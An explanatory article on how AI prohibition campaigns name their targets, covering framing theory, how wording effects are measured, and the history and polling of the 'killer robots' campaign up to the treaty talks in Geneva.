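# What AI prohibition campaigns call the thing they oppose: "killer robots", "extinction risk", "red lines" and "superintelligence"

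## What a campaign name does and how its effect is measured

Since 2012 several international campaigns have asked governments to ban or limit some form of artificial intelligence (AI), and the public knows most of them by a phrase of two or three words. "Killer robots" are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. "Extinction risk" is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. "Red lines" are absolute limits on what AI may do or what people may use it for. Campaigners who want to ban "superintelligence" use the word to mean AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

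Each phrase stands for a long argument about technology, law and probability. Most people never read the argument and see only the phrase, in a headline or a poll question, so campaigners choose their wording carefully and often disagree about it. Two kinds of research help in judging these disagreements. Linguists and political scientists have written since the 1930s about how a few words come to stand for an argument, and survey researchers have developed ways to test whether a particular wording changes what people think or do.

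### How a phrase comes to carry an argument

A condensing symbol (also called a "condensation symbol") is a short word, phrase or image that stands for a whole argument and calls up the feelings attached to it. The idea passed into linguistics from Freud's account of dreams, in which one image fuses several. *Symbolism* (Sapir, 1934), an entry for an encyclopedia of the social sciences, distinguishes two kinds of symbol. A referential symbol is an agreed device for pointing at something. Telegraph clicks are a nearly pure case, since they carry a message and nobody has feelings about them. A condensation symbol replaces the direct expression of a feeling and releases the tension behind it. Sapir's pure case was an obsessive patient's washing ritual.

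Most symbols in actual use are mixtures. Sapir counted slogans among them, because they look like plain reference and easily turn into emotional ritual. He was wary of the mixture. A national flag, on his account, can have "peculiar potency and even danger" because people take the feeling it arouses for a mere reference to a country. The same confusion is possible with "killer robots": a speaker who uses the phrase seems only to be pointing at a class of weapon, and the listener gets a verdict on the weapon in the same breath. (Sapir traced the power of symbols to repressed feelings, in line with the psychoanalysis of his day. The study of campaign slogans can do without that part.)

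In *Verbal Behavior and Politics* (1976), the political scientist Doris Graber made the idea more usable by describing a condensation symbol as a phrase that touches a listener's basic values and makes the listener ready to act. Such a phrase brings a vivid picture to mind, arouses emotion, and classifies and judges the thing it names, all at once. "American Dream", for example, immediately calls up a self-made person with a secure income, even though that picture fits most American lives poorly. David Kaufer and Kathleen Carley argued in a 1993 article on condensation symbols that strong ones get their force from links to many other ideas in the setting where people use them. They also observed that a group can compress its picture of a problem so far that deciding what to do about it becomes a matter of deciding what to call it. On this view, a diplomat who agrees to write "killer robot"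 into a draft treaty has already conceded much of what is being negotiated.

Murray Edelman, another political scientist, proposed a mechanism in *Language and Social Problems*. He argued that beliefs about a social problem form patterns, and that mentioning any one theme evokes the whole pattern. In one pattern the political system is sound, while in a rival pattern the authorities serve elites, the people who suffer from the problem are victims, and the system is exploitative. A speaker who mentions "victims" therefore needs to say little else for listeners to think of the rest of the second pattern.

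This mechanism is limited because a phrase can only call up a pattern that the listener already holds. Boussaguet and Faucher similarly write in *Symbolic Policy* that symbols move the people who recognise them. Most adults have seen a murderous robot in a film, but it is much less clear how many had any picture of "superintelligence" before campaigners took up the word.

Edelman also argued, more pessimistically, that symbols can calm people down. Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, distinguished an interest in resources (goods, or freedom to act) from an interest in symbols which suggest that somebody has dealt with a threat. A law can satisfy the public's interest in symbols without changing who has the resources. Edelman (1985), in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, the reissue of a book from the 1960s, looks more broadly at how politics shapes what people want, fear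 and regard as possible. Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, highlights that book's claim that the provisions of a regulatory law that matter least for who gets what receive the most publicity, while those that matter most receive the least. Supporters of a campaign with a famous name may similarly be satisfied once a statute bears the name, whatever the statute permits.

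Kling applied the argument to Elizabeth Warren, who was then helping to set up a US consumer finance protection agency, and predicted that banks would extract more from the public with her in place than before. One reader objected in the comments that if Warren were only a symbol, the banks would have no reason to fight her. Another wondered whether the fight was just for show. Even so, the amount opponents spend on fighting a campaign name is a crude test of whether it has substance, because opponents with money at stake seldom spend much of it resisting an empty phrase.

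### Framing, and what movements use it for

Choosing a condensing symbol is part of what scholars call framing. To frame, Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing*, is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame may define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many sentences do none. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which journalists used to present a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

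A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described identical programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Support for the certain option fell to 22%.

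The 50-point swing from a change of wording probably overstates what a slogan can do on a real issue, where people bring their own convictions. The disease was imaginary, so no participant had an opinion about it beforehand. Entman cites polling on AIDS in which majorities backed patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties and compulsory testing when it stressed public health. But someone strongly committed to civil liberties might reject compulsory testing under either wording. Entman warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the reader.

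Entman also explains the advantage of introducing a name early. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, he notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" is in general use, a speaker who uses a different term risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. A campaign's opponents can end up using its vocabulary to answer it.

Entman wrote mainly about news, but activists also need to get people to act. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide a movement's framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies what is wrong and who is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes what to do about it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part.

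Movements can split over any of these tasks. The nuclear disarmament groups of the 1980s agreed that there was a nuclear threat but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology, or one or both superpowers. American opponents of the death penalty split over the remedy, with abolitionists on one side and lawyers who tried to save their clients one at a time on the other. Benford and Snow report some evidence that choosing a problem and a cause narrows the solutions that sound reasonable, so a name that states only the problem may already favour one policy over another.

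Benford studied how nuclear disarmament activists persuaded each other to act, and he found four kinds of appeal: to the severity of the threat, to its urgency, to efficacy (the belief that acting will work) and to propriety, or duty. Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. The study covered one movement and found this effect among the activists themselves, but it still gives AI campaigns a reason to doubt that the most frightening name is necessarily the one that gets the most people to act.

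AI campaigns mostly work across borders, among people who have different governments and often different languages. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink wrote the standard account of such campaigns in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*, which applies their ideas to the campaign to ban landmines, starts from their point that activist networks lack power in the traditional sense and have to rely on information, ideas and strategy to change the setting in which states make policy. Keck and Sikkink sorted the networks' tactics into four kinds. Information politics means supplying usable facts quickly. Leverage politics means bringing in a powerful ally, and accountability politics means holding governments to promises they have already made. Symbolic politics means using symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation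 for people who are often far away.

In one of their cases, campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s replaced the term "female circumcision" with "female genital mutilation". The old term invited comparison with male circumcision, which many listeners regarded as a private or cultural matter. The new term avoided that comparison and presented the practice as violence against women. Neither the practice nor the remedy campaigners wanted had changed.

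### Object, remedy and consequence

A simpler division than Entman's or Benford and Snow's is enough for comparing the names of AI campaigns. A name can refer to an *object* (the thing to stop), a *remedy* (what somebody should do about it), a *consequence* (what happens otherwise), or any combination of these. The four main names differ greatly in how they cover these three parts.

| Name | Object | Remedy | Consequence |
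|---|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" | Weapons that select and attack targets on their own | – | Suggested by "killer" |
| "Red lines" | – | Limits without exceptions | – |
| "Superintelligence ban" | AI far beyond human ability | A ban | – |
| "Extinction risk" | – | – | The death of all humans |

The gaps matter because listeners fill them in for themselves. "Red lines" calls for limits without specifying where they lie, so people who would draw them in different places can sign the same statement. People who accept that there is an extinction risk may favour a treaty, more safety research, or no action at all. "Superintelligence ban" leaves much less room for interpretation because it commits supporters to a policy, but it doesn't give newcomers a reason to support that policy. "Killer robots" names an object, and the word "killer" adds a moral judgement, which makes the term the closest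 of the four to a complete frame in Entman's sense. None of the four identifies who is to blame, although blame is half of what Benford and Snow mean by diagnosis.

Because the names fill different places in the table, campaigners can combine them. They can demand a red line against superintelligence because of extinction risk without repeating themselves. For the same reason, a test of names from different places compares unlike things. If a survey found that "extinction risk" worries more people than "red lines" does, the result would be little evidence of which name is better, because only the first refers to a danger. A fair test compares names from the same place, as when researchers compare "killer robots" with "autonomous weapons", two names for one object. Another sound method is to add one element at a time, for example by asking about the same ban with and without a stated consequence.

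### Ways of measuring the effect

Social movement researchers were slow to measure these effects. In a critique of the field he had helped found, Benford (1997) argued that it was time for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame their causes. The evidence on AI campaigns comes from four kinds of study, mostly done outside that field.

In an opinion poll, everyone in a sample of the population answers the same question. The poll therefore measures the level of support on a given date under one wording, and cannot show how much that wording affected the answers.

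A wording experiment solves that problem by splitting the sample at random. Half the respondents might read a question about "killer robots" and half the same question about "autonomous weapons". The two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else apart from small chance differences, so researchers can attribute any larger gap in the answers to the wording. The method is somewhat artificial because respondents see the phrase only once, with no opponent to mock it or offer another. In politics, as Entman points out, rival frames compete for the same audience.

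A wording experiment also cannot show which answer is the public's real opinion. Entman imagines an issue that wins 40, 50 or 60% approval depending on the frame. People could call one of those figures the real opinion only if they first agreed on which frame was the most accurate and fair, and that is usually what they are arguing about.

In a message test, people read longer texts or watch videos that make different arguments, and researchers then ask for their views or invite them to act. Ideally, a control group sees something unrelated. This is closer to real campaigning but less precise, because two videos also differ in speaker, length, examples and tone. If one does better, researchers can't be sure that the name it used was the reason.

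Campaign consultants also use focus groups with dials. A few dozen people watch a speech or an advertisement, and each turns a dial up or down as their feelings change. The average appears as a moving line, so an analyst can see it dip at a particular word. The groups are too small and too selectively recruited to support estimates for a whole country. The discussion afterwards requires even more caution because one participant can lead the rest, as Entman notes of focus groups in general. Dial readings are less prone to this problem when people give them privately, before anyone has spoken.

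Whatever the study design, researchers have to choose which outcome to measure. *Concern* is how worried people say they are. *Policy support* is whether they favour a particular measure. *Action* covers signing, writing to a representative, protesting and voting. Benford and Snow describe the step from agreement to action as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades". The disarmament case suggests that a message can raise concern while weakening the will to act. Studies of action also vary in the quality of their evidence. Opening and signing a petition is better evidence than saying in a survey that one would sign it, because signing takes at least a minute and saying so takes no effort.

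Surveys largely miss whether people repeat the name. *Memes, condensation symbols, and the changing landscape of political rhetoric* (2022), which analyzes a 2019 poster of US Representative Ilhan Omar, argues that such messages succeed by getting people to react to them and copy them, and that winning arguments has little to do with it. A phrase that doesn't change survey respondents' views could still dominate a debate because journalists and opponents keep using it.

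### An invented example

It is easy to read too much into small differences between wordings. In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a ban on some AI system, randomly giving half of them wording A and half wording B. Of the 500 people who read wording A, 300 (60%) say yes, compared with 270 (54%) of the 500 who read wording B. Wording A seems to raise support by six percentage points.

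Another random split of the same population would have given slightly different figures. The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such survey to the next:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 500) = √(0.00048 + 0.00050) ≈ 0.031

The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. By the usual 95% convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 6.1 points here, so the six-point gap falls just short of significance. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from just below zero to a little over 12 points, so the data are consistent with the wording having no effect or a very large one.

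The wording may still have an effect. If one fewer person had said yes to wording B, the gap would have been 6.2 points and would have passed the threshold. That threshold is a convention, and 6.0 and 6.2 points are practically the same evidence. The near miss mostly shows that the survey was too small for the question. Even if wording A really did raise the share saying yes by six points, a survey of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. The pollster would need nearly 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the firm weights its answers to match the population, because weighting usually makes estimates less precise.

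The opposite error, finding a difference where none exists, is as common. A campaign that tests ten separate pairs of names, with no real difference within any pair, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. A claim that a certain name tested best is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many others the campaign tried.

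## "Killer robots": choosing the name and the first tests of it, 2007–2016

### From roboticists' warnings to a campaign

"Killer robots" was in print five years before anyone campaigned under the name. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in something that would normally count as a war crime, and considered candidates including the weapon's programmers and the officer who ordered its use. That August, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in the *Guardian* of a coming robot arms race and called for international legislation. He wrote that armed forces were about to hand decisions about human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid", in a passage reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007).

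By 2009 Sharkey had written an article titled "March of the killer robots" and was courting journalists because armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). That year a group of scholars set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), as Sharkey, by then its chairman, later told a House of Lords committee. ICRAC proposed an international norm against autonomous weapons in 2010. In April 2012 Article 36, which specialises in weapons and humanitarian law, became the first non-governmental organisation (NGO) to suggest an outright ban. Its statement called the weapons "autonomous armed robots", a name that did not catch on.

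The large disarmament groups had stayed away until then because of the hype, according to Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who had followed the issue since 2007. She writes in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) that journalists were already adding references to *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to their reports on military robotics. When ICRAC asked humanitarian disarmament campaigners for help, they refused because they expected people to dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up fears taken from Hollywood films.

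In October 2012, Human Rights Watch joined ICRAC and five other NGOs in founding a coalition to seek a pre-emptive ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020). A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published the report *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*.

Carpenter wrote about the report on the political science blog Duck of Minerva the day it appeared, and thought it had greatly sharpened the "killer robot" frame. Earlier critics had often conflated autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones. Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop" (who decides on each attack), "on the loop" (who supervises and can intervene) and "out of the loop", and focused on the last group. It also put the protection of civilians ahead of other arguments, because humanitarian lawyers and armed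 forces were most likely to listen to that one. A reader replied that this was a weak foundation because campaigners would get stuck in disputes about what software can't do. The reader thought their best argument was that people have a right not to die on a machine's decision.

The campaign launched publicly on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped "friendly" robot crossed Parliament Square in London handing out bumper stickers. In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) find the campaign puzzling because the weapons had no identifiable victims yet, no government was willing to sponsor a ban, and two other global disarmament campaigns were already competing for attention and staff. They also consider the case for a ban too complex for a simple, catchy message. They explain the launch by the professional networks among disarmament campaigners, who move between organisations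 and compete to be first on a new issue. If they are right, these networks, rather than the name, brought about the campaign, and the name gave experienced campaigners a simple way to introduce a case that was hard to state.

### Why the founders preferred it to "autonomous weapons"

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, told Nextgov that the organisation used the phrase in its report's title "to be provocative and get attention" (*So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?*, 2014). Wareham called this "shameless campaigning and advocacy" and a good way to begin a conversation about real problems. Wareham also gave a second reason: "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot." The name therefore makes a ban harder to oppose even if it doesn't frighten the public. Opposing a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" sounds like a technical position, but a diplomat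 who opposes a ban on killer robots has to explain the resulting headlines at home.

Governments and manufacturers, by contrast, have long given weapons mild names. Charles Kauffman, a researcher cited by Nextgov, argues that the names become milder as the weapons become more powerful. The United States called one of its nuclear missiles the "Peacekeeper".

The campaign also had a defensive reason for using the name. Journalists would mention *Terminator* anyway, so some campaigners thought it better to raise the subject themselves and then put it aside. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that science fiction would otherwise be "the elephant in the room". The hype that had put NGOs off the issue became a reason for the name. Campaigners then tried to soften its associations. They named the friendly robot David Wreckham, chose a plain logo of gears and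 crosshairs, and stated in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator. With governments and military lawyers, they mostly used "fully autonomous weapons".

Campaigners did not agree on what the name covered. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that publicly backed the cause in 2014, defined a killer robot as one that could decide to use lethal force without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's definition was wider and included robots that could choose to use any force against a person, lethal or not. Wareham told Nextgov that there had been a push away from a single definition, at least partly because the organisations' goals differed and sometimes conflicted. Clearpath, for instance, had the US and Canadian militaries as customers. Its chief technology officer, Ryan Gariepy, found the phrase "killer robot" a little sensationalist and not very specific,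 but was prepared to use it if society needed it to address the issue.

### A future machine that decides to kill

"Killer robot" suggests a machine that acts like a person. "Robot" implies a body and some kind of mind, and people normally use "killer" for someone who chose to kill. "Autonomous weapon" describes equipment with an unusual property. Making the machine sound like a person supports the campaign's main moral claim, that a machine should never have the authority to take a human life.

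The name "killer robots" also leaves out the commander. Schmitt (2013) opened his legal reply to *Losing Humanity* with a line from Seneca: "A sword is never a killer, it is a tool in the killer's hands." On that view, somebody always decides to deploy the weapon, sets the limits of its task and answers for the result. Human Rights Watch discussed commanders at length, and accepted that one who used such a weapon in order to kill civilians would be criminally liable. But it argued that it would be unfair to hold commanders accountable for attacks they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability as well. The two sides disagree about whether ordering a weapon's deployment amounts to a decision about each person it kills, and the name "killer robots" assumes that it does not.

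The name also emphasizes that the weapons belong to the future. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* describes fully autonomous weapons as the number one *future* threat to civilians and notes that most people accept they do not yet exist. This helps a campaign because states find it easier to renounce weapons they don't own. They had already done so once, with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

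In *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, an Inverse interview from about the start of 2017, Chris Jenks argued that the emphasis on the future was a mistake. Jenks was a law professor at Southern Methodist University who had researched drones for the Pentagon. The working definition in the debate covered any system able to "select and engage targets without human intervention". In his view, some weapons in service already fit it, including the automated defensive mode of the US Patriot missile system. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot system misidentified a Royal Air Force fighter as a missile and shot it down, killing its two crew. A ban on everything within the definition would therefore require states to retire equipment they rely on, which Jenks thought unrealistic. He suspected that much of the campaign began in "post-drone angst" among groups unpleasantly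 surprised by the outcome of the argument over drones. He also thought that a loose definition suited governments that wanted to appear to be reaching an agreement without doing so.

Wareham answered that Patriot systems were "absolutely not" within the proposed ban, that the ban was pre-emptive, and that governments would settle the definitions. Human Rights Watch offers a fuller defence by distinguishing *automatic* weapons, which follow fixed commands in a structured environment with little room for variation, from *autonomous* ones, which would have more freedom to determine their own actions in an open environment. On this account, Patriot missiles, the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun and Israel's Iron Dome are automatic. They defend mainly against incoming objects, and an operator monitors them or can override them.

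This reply addresses the fear that a treaty would cover existing air defences, but it is less convincing as a defence of the definition, since the phrase Jenks quoted refers to neither open environments nor supervision. The Dutch government, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, says that these systems must operate more automatically as the threat grows and the time to respond shrinks. An operator who has only a few seconds to overrule a machine may nominally be in the loop but have little real control. Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile was one of the harder cases then in development. A person chooses its initial target, but its designers meant it to fly for several hundred miles out of contact and then identify and attack an enemy ship automatically.

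Jenks overstated his case when he charged that campaigners simply ignored present-day weapons. He also offered drones as an example, although a person made the final decision to fire from the armed drones then in use. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report had identified "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons under development in at least six countries. Anyone who read past the report's title could find this, but somebody who knew only the phrase "killer robots" would have had no reason to think of a missile battery from 2003.

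### The charge of scare tactics

Critics attacked the name before the campaign launched. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed supporters under the subject line "Sign the Petition: Stop Killer Robots". It wrote that such a robot might fail to see that a child running into the street with a toy gun was no threat, or to understand a mother pleading for her child's life. In *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, Wittes (2013) published the email on the legal blog Lawfare and asked Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch whether this was the serious conversation he had said he wanted.

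Malinowski conceded that the language was "clearly over-simplified" and said he would not have been comfortable using it himself. But he argued that large organisations have to simplify when they raise money or collect signatures, and that policymakers need to know that the public would be horrified by a certain outcome. He wrote that campaigners sometimes had to "establish the red lines" before a more thoughtful discussion of how to meet the goal. His examples of red lines were slogans, including "Ban killer robots!".

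Gregory McNeal, a legal commentator, replied in *Forbes* a few days later, and Wittes (2013) reprinted a long extract in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*. McNeal did not accept that the email was an overheated fundraising appeal, because the organisation's own experts talked the same way. They used the phrase throughout a video called "Pull the Plug on Killer Robots", and Steve Goose, who directed the arms division, used it repeatedly in an article about the future of war. McNeal concluded that fear was central to the strategy and that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify questions it admitted were highly complex. He argued that an organisation that wants officials to know how horrified the public will be is, by its own description, running a fear campaign.

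Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that the charge made sense only if people were more afraid of the weapons when they were called killer robots. She had just tested this and found almost no difference. She concluded that the public feared the machines with or without the label, so NGOs were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

Her reply answers McNeal less well than it seems to. He was writing mainly about what Human Rights Watch was trying to do, and it could have tried to frighten people even if it failed. He also objected to the whole email appeal, with its mother and child, and the two-word label was the least vivid part of it. A survey that swaps one term for another cannot show whether the email frightened anyone. Campaign members gave better evidence of their intentions when they told Carpenter in conversation that the label "was always more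 about engaging the media", which supports the campaign's side. Wareham's later remarks to Nextgov are consistent with this.

Others worried instead that the name was too silly to frighten anybody. One of Carpenter's readers called it comic-book language that would help opponents belittle a serious issue. An Irish Times columnist made the same complaint in *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*. The columnist granted that the term would win more attention than "autonomous weapons" but doubted that it did the cause much good. Carpenter had treated fear and ridicule as rival hypotheses and reported little evidence of either.

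### Carpenter's survey, May 2013

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Carpenter between 10 and 12 May 2013, matching them to the population on age, sex, race, income, education, party and several other traits. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the wordings. In the first question, respondents read that drones have a human controller, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions independently. YouGov then asked half the sample how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous robotic weapons in war". For the other half, "lethal robots" replaced "robotic weapons".

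The second question was about the activists. Half the respondents read that some non-profit citizen groups had launched "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and the other half read that the groups had launched "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". All of them read that the groups sought a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", and said whether they would support such a campaign. The results below combine the two wordings of each question.

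| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour or support | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat favour or support | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly oppose | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Of the Americans surveyed, 55% opposed fully autonomous weapons, 26% favoured them and 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter noted in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that opposition ran across the political spectrum and was strongest on the far right and far left. Serving soldiers, veterans and military families were more opposed than the general public.

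Carpenter reported that any differences between the effects of the terms fell within the survey's margin of error, which was 3.6 percentage points. That figure applies to a single percentage from the whole sample. The margin for a difference between two halves of the sample is about 7 points, because halving the sample multiplies the margin by √2 and subtracting one half's result from the other's multiplies it by √2 again. Even if the two halves gave identical answers, the data would be compatible with the name raising or lowering support by several points. But the survey is evidence against a large effect, such as 15 points, and McNeal's picture of a public frightened by a label seems to require an effect of about that size.

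The wording of the questions limits the result further. Only the second question used the words "killer robots", and only in an organisation's title. The alternative version gave a description instead of a title and said "ban" instead of "stop", so more than the name of the weapons changed. By that point every respondent had also just read about weapons that choose targets and fire with no human in the loop, a description that conveys most of what the phrase could. The survey therefore did not test how people react to "killer robots" in a headline, where they have nothing else to go on. Carpenter went further than the questions allow when she wrote in 2014 that Americans were "equally horrified" by autonomous weapons and by killer robots, because respondents had rated "lethal robots" as weapons but had rated only a campaign named after killer robots.

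The reasons people gave are better evidence on the charge of hype. Carpenter, who described the results for Good Authority, asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words and sorted the explanations. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Very few mentioned a robot uprising, though one undecided respondent brought up "the terminator in real life". Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. People may give more respectable reasons than the ones that moved them, so this doesn't prove that films and headlines had no influence, though a separate check in the same survey found that having *Terminator* in mind had no significant effect. It is also hard to attribute these answers to a two-word slogan that half the sample never saw.

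Campaigners said the name was meant mainly to work on journalists, but none of this evidence shows whether it did. In 2013 Carpenter thought the name did seem to affect coverage. A year later she stressed that the press had used killer-robot imagery long before the campaign existed. Both could be true if the name sustained an interest that journalists already had.

### Horowitz's experiment, 2016

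Political scientists kept arguing about public opinion on these weapons because it had a possible legal use. The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war dating from 1899, protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch had cited the clause against autonomous weapons, and Carpenter's 55% figure seemed to support that argument.

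Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm that opposition was in an experiment published in *Research & Politics*. He asked some people a question much like Carpenter's and gave others a military context first. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes the design. He told some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Some scenarios also involved protecting US troops. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when they appeared more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

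When given no context, 48% of Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter's criticism of the study. Support was 12 points higher than in Carpenter's 2013 survey, but this is poor evidence of a trend because Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), while Carpenter's respondents matched the national population.

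Carpenter objected that the scenarios leaned one way. Horowitz had tested the weapons' possible benefits and none of the dangers that her own respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing. Some people will accept torture if a pollster stipulates a ticking bomb and a method that works, and their answers show when expediency overrides conscience. (Her post also states that 50% remained strongly opposed under the favourable scenarios, a figure that is hard to reconcile with a baseline of 48% and a rise in support.)

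Horowitz replied that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because most people who took a side already opposed them. He said the informative test was whether arguments in favour could change their minds, and that it would have been strong evidence of a settled public conscience if they could not. He added that most people know little about such weapons and form their views as politicians and activists argue, so an answer given "in a vacuum" may not last. The defence is reasonable for a study of how firm opposition is, but it leaves open how far a paragraph about dead civilians would have increased that opposition. Horowitz strongly suspected that opposition would rise if respondents read that the weapons were definitively worse than others, but he had not tested it.

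Horowitz's experiment did not directly test the name, since he varied the circumstances of use and not what he called the weapons. Compared with Carpenter's survey, it suggests that information about soldiers' lives and military effectiveness can change opinion more than a different label does. But the two studies used different samples and questions three years apart, and neither tested both changes on the same people. Campaigns could still take a warning from the experiment, because people who dislike killer robots in the abstract may feel differently when a government tells them that the weapons will bring their own troops home.

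Horowitz also pointed out, in a longer version of his reply, that someone who says no to autonomous weapons may object to the autonomy or simply to weapons. This problem affects Carpenter's questions as well as his own. The term "killer robots" makes the two objections even harder to separate, because a robot under a soldier's remote control can kill too. To learn which objection people had, a pollster would have to ask some of them about the same machine with a human at the controls.

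## "Killer robots" in treaty talks and later experiments, 2016–2026

The campaign's founders chose "killer robots" with journalists and the public in mind, but only governments can make a treaty. Since 2014 governments have discussed the weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Diplomats there call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Three informal meetings led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017 with a mandate to discuss and report but not negotiate. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

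By spring 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, but only 30 CCW members supported its call for a ban. Sympathetic scholars began to ask whether the way it presented its case was partly to blame.

### A strategy borrowed from earlier bans

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compared the campaign with two successful ones, against blinding laser weapons (banned in 1995) and anti-personnel landmines (banned in 1997). It concluded that the campaign had copied a strategy that suited those weapons but fitted autonomous ones poorly.

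The earlier campaigners described how a weapon injures people, showed that this breaks an established rule of war, and demanded a treaty banning it. Landmine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, figures from field hospitals, and studies showing that mines made little difference to the outcome of wars. Opponents of laser weapons could describe permanent blindness, an injury that everyone can imagine and most people dread. Each argument could be put in a short sentence, such as "mines maim civilians" or "blinding is cruel".

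"Ban killer robots" sounds like "ban anti-personnel landmines", but it is much harder to turn into a treaty because nobody can clearly define what to ban. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, since a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer picked the target. They may also look exactly like remotely controlled weapons. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and operators can use it for some tasks and not others.

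Rosert and Sauer called the name "a double-edged sword". It is simple and dramatic, and the media like it, but they usually add a picture of the Terminator. That picture makes the weapons look futuristic, which lets opponents of a ban dismiss the talks as premature speculation.

The history of the laser ban gives this criticism some weight. When laser weapons first came up in the 1970s, diplomats treated them as one of several "future weapons", and they seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. States still renounced laser weapons early, but only after the technology had advanced, some variants had appeared on the battlefield, and the weapons no longer seemed like science fiction. In that later, successful attempt, campaigners concentrated on a familiar injury.

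Rosert and Sauer also criticised the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. That argument depends on the limits of current technology, and they thought autonomous weapons might eventually comply with the law as well as remotely operated ones do. Such improvements would not weaken the argument that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity.

They recommended that campaigners lead with the argument from dignity, demand a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and press for majority voting within the CCW before taking the issue elsewhere. They acknowledged that they could not say how much each part of a strategy matters, because they had two successes and one unfinished case to compare.

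### Over-securitization

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) made a harsher version of the criticism in *When stigmatization does not work*. In security studies, to "securitize" an issue is to present it as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. They define *over-securitization* as manipulating knowledge about a problem, not necessarily intentionally, so that it appears far more urgent and important than it would in a debate among experts. In their view, the campaign alarmed people and won allies, and this success made a ban harder to achieve.

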